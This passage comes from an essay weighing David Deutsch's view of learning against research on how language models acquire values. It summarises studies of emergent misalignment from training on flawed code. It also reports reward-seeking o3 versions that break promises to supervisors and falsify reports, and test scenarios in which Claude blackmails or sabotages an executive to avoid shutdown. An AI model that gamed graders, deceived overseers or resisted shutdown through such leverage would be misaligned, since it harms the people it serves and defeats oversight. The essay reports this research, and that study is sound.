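This is a stronger result than the ambiguity of 2, 4, 6. Solomonoff's ideal learner can overcome that ambiguity well enough to predict what comes next. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine can predict everything the woman will do, but those predictions still don't reveal what she wants.

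Yet people often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions we didn't learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. Deutsch could say that we guess explanations and reject bad ones, such as "she always does what she values least", which gives no reason why anyone would be like that. But this relies on a standard for what counts as a sensible reason to act, and we didn't get that standard from her behaviour either.

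### What children bring to their upbringing

Children may be born with some of these assumptions and with a tendency to mind when other people suffer. If so, telling a boy that hitting hurts his sister works partly because he already dislikes seeing her cry, and the same words might have no effect on a machine. Deutsch told Pinker that at most one child in 100 million or so grows up to be a serious danger to society, and that we could do even better with AGIs if we took the problem seriously. But that record comes from bringing up human children, who may be born with these advantages.

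It is hard to establish what children start with. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who pushed it down, but a later replication with more than 500 infants found no preference. Twins provide better evidence. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues studied callousness in seven-year-old twins and attributed about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest to genes. Deutsch distrusts such figures, because genes can affect how other people treat a child and so what the child learns. He could add that people can override inborn urges, as hunger strikers do, but that doesn't show that anyone could develop decent values without inborn feelings to build on.

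Language models probably absorb many of our normative assumptions without a childhood, because they train on an enormous amount of text in which people praise, blame and make excuses for one another. Whether they also act on those assumptions is a separate question, since a person can know a good deal about what others value and still cheat them, as con men do.

### What a model makes of bad code

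If developers can instil a value directly, a model should end up with the one they chose, but if it has to recreate the value, it will end up with whatever idea it forms from its lessons, which may surprise them. On Deutsch's view, it should also be able to find fault with that idea. Values can clearly be instilled in some ways. Copying a model's weights copies its values, and a student model can pick up its teacher's liking for owls by training on lists of numbers the teacher generated. Most developers, however, teach values with examples, scores and written principles.

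In a 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

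*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. One model trained on bad car maintenance advice, when asked how to make money quickly, suggested robbing a bank. Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rewarding bad advice in this way produced broad misconduct too. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that the training drew on something already present in the model. They found a pattern in its internal activity associated with toxic characters. Strengthening this pattern made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the misbehaving models behave better.

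These models went from examples to a general idea that nobody had put into the lessons, which fits the view that learners recreate values. But the model seems to have selected a familiar type of villain from its earlier training text rather than invented a character, and nothing in the lessons tested whether it was the right one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also stress that the effect varies a great deal across test questions, and they found that a model's internal activity before the bad lessons could help to predict which answers the lessons would affect.

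The same lessons can have a different effect if they come with a different reason. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) left the insecure code as it was but told the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant". When they tested it without that instruction, the model still wrote insecure code, but it showed much less general malice than a model trained without the instruction. They suggest that the instruction may have accounted for the bad code, so the model did not have to become malicious in general. This sounds like a learner looking for the purpose behind an action. They also suggest a more mechanical explanation, that the instruction already makes bad answers more likely, so training has less to change. The experiment fits both views of how models acquire values.

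It is harder to tell whether the problem has gone. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples removed the misconduct their tests could detect in a model trained on insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that misconduct can remain in situations that resemble the bad training examples. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave a malign answer 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Models trained on insecure code could still misbehave when asked to answer in the form of code, even after 10,000 good examples. If the good examples were meant as criticism, they seem to have taught these models in which situations not to misbehave.

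### Keeping a promise when the grader is watching

Reinforcement learning is the closest thing in AI to the rewards that Deutsch warns about. A model that earns high scores for honesty may have come to value honesty, or it may have come to value whatever the grader rewards. Its behavior would be the same in either case as long as the grader rewards honesty.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what the model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the opposite. They then gave each copy a programming task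 in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points at the early stage and 78 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, also showed a much larger difference at the late stage. Højmark and colleagues ran similar comparisons on harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more on average, though the evidence was mixed on some sets. The model's behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts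 that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and OpenAI's leaders.

So the rewards instilled something other than what their designers wanted. This supports Deutsch's view that a learner under constant reward may learn to seek the reward, and it resembles his complaint that schools teach obedience. But it doesn't support his claim that rewards are poison to creative thought, because reinforcement learning also made models like o3 much better at solving hard problems. Deutsch can reply that solving problems to order isn't thinking, but then he needs other evidence that rewards do harm, and his best evidence comes from people.

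### Does it help to give reasons?

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, setting out the character and values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic mostly explains its reasons instead of listing rules, and hopes Claude will examine these values and come to hold them as its own. This is close to what Deutsch recommends. But the constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping make biological weapons, which Claude is supposed to respect even when it can't answer an argument for an exception. Deutsch thinks no idea should be closed to a thinking machine, though many parents who encourage their children to argue also have one or two rules that aren't open for discussion.

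*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of whether including reasons in training makes a difference. The researchers used invented situations in which an AI can protect itself or its goals by doing something wrong. In one, it reads a company's emails and discovers that the executive about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 did something seriously wrong, such as blackmail or sabotage, in 22 per cent of the tests. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations reduced this to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed the ethics of its choice, the figure fell to about 3 per cent.

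A very different set of lessons, in which a user faced a moral dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, worked just as well with far less text. The model had never practised resisting temptation itself, so it must have applied something more general than a habit. A model that has seen only the right actions may be like Eleanor, who had only her friend's verdict.

The examples with reasons may have been better in other ways too. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely, misconduct rose to 19 per cent. The advice without that step presumably also contained reasons, so their quality matters. These results fit the view that a model has to grasp a principle to apply it in new situations, but also the view that values can be instilled, since Anthropic chose the principles and the model then acted on them.

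In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a small model on documents that gave different reasons for an assistant's cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by a belief that good things should be affordable, and the other's by a fondness for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed those preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The cheese examples fit either value, as Deutsch would expect, but the written explanations were enough to determine which value each copy learned from them.

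In a more serious test, similar to the one with the executive's emails, Li and colleagues compared three sets of principles: five rules, the same rules with reasons, and the same rules broken down into many more detailed ones. Both longer versions led to better conduct than the bare rules. Giving reasons worked better than adding detail at preventing one kind of failure, in which a model twists a rule to justify doing harm. In one of the two models tested, this happened in 20 per cent of cases with the bare rules, 12 per cent with the detailed rules and 2 per cent with the reasons. Still, the improvement from detailed rules counts against the view that only understanding will do.

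### Knowing the charter and choosing the cheapest crew

The effect of explanations doesn't always last. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose crews for trading voyages. The models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules even when this costs more. They then learned from 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. When tested on cases where the charter favoured a more expensive crew, the largest model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. That fell to 13 per cent if 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, showed a dispatcher choosing the cheapest crew against the charter.

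Baines and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the method, and for developers it is, since a few bad examples could easily slip into their data. But a learner that corrects its guesses should respond in much this way. The documents had led the model to favour the guess "follow the charter", which fits 98 per cent of the examples. "Choose the cheapest" fits all of them, so the 164 exceptions refute the first guess, just as 5-10-15 refuted "going up by two".

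Although the model's choices had changed, its answers in ordinary conversation still endorsed the charter about as often as before. In a related experiment that used reinforcement learning and let a model reason before choosing, the model's reasoning often considered the charter and sometimes quoted it word for word, but the model picked the cheapest crew anyway. The documents had taught it the charter's contents, but these no longer determined its choices.

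Baines and colleagues also tested two rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later examples. The largest model followed them 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had never read about the charter. The improvement was smaller when the documents only described the rules and never showed anyone following them. So describing a value affected the model's conduct, but much less than showing it did. Companies may get better results because their training is longer and more varied.

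The clearest evidence for Deutsch would be a model that found a real fault in the values its developers had given it and persuaded them that its own were better. These experiments were designed to measure how closely a model keeps to the values its developers intended, so a model that had improved on those values would have scored lower.
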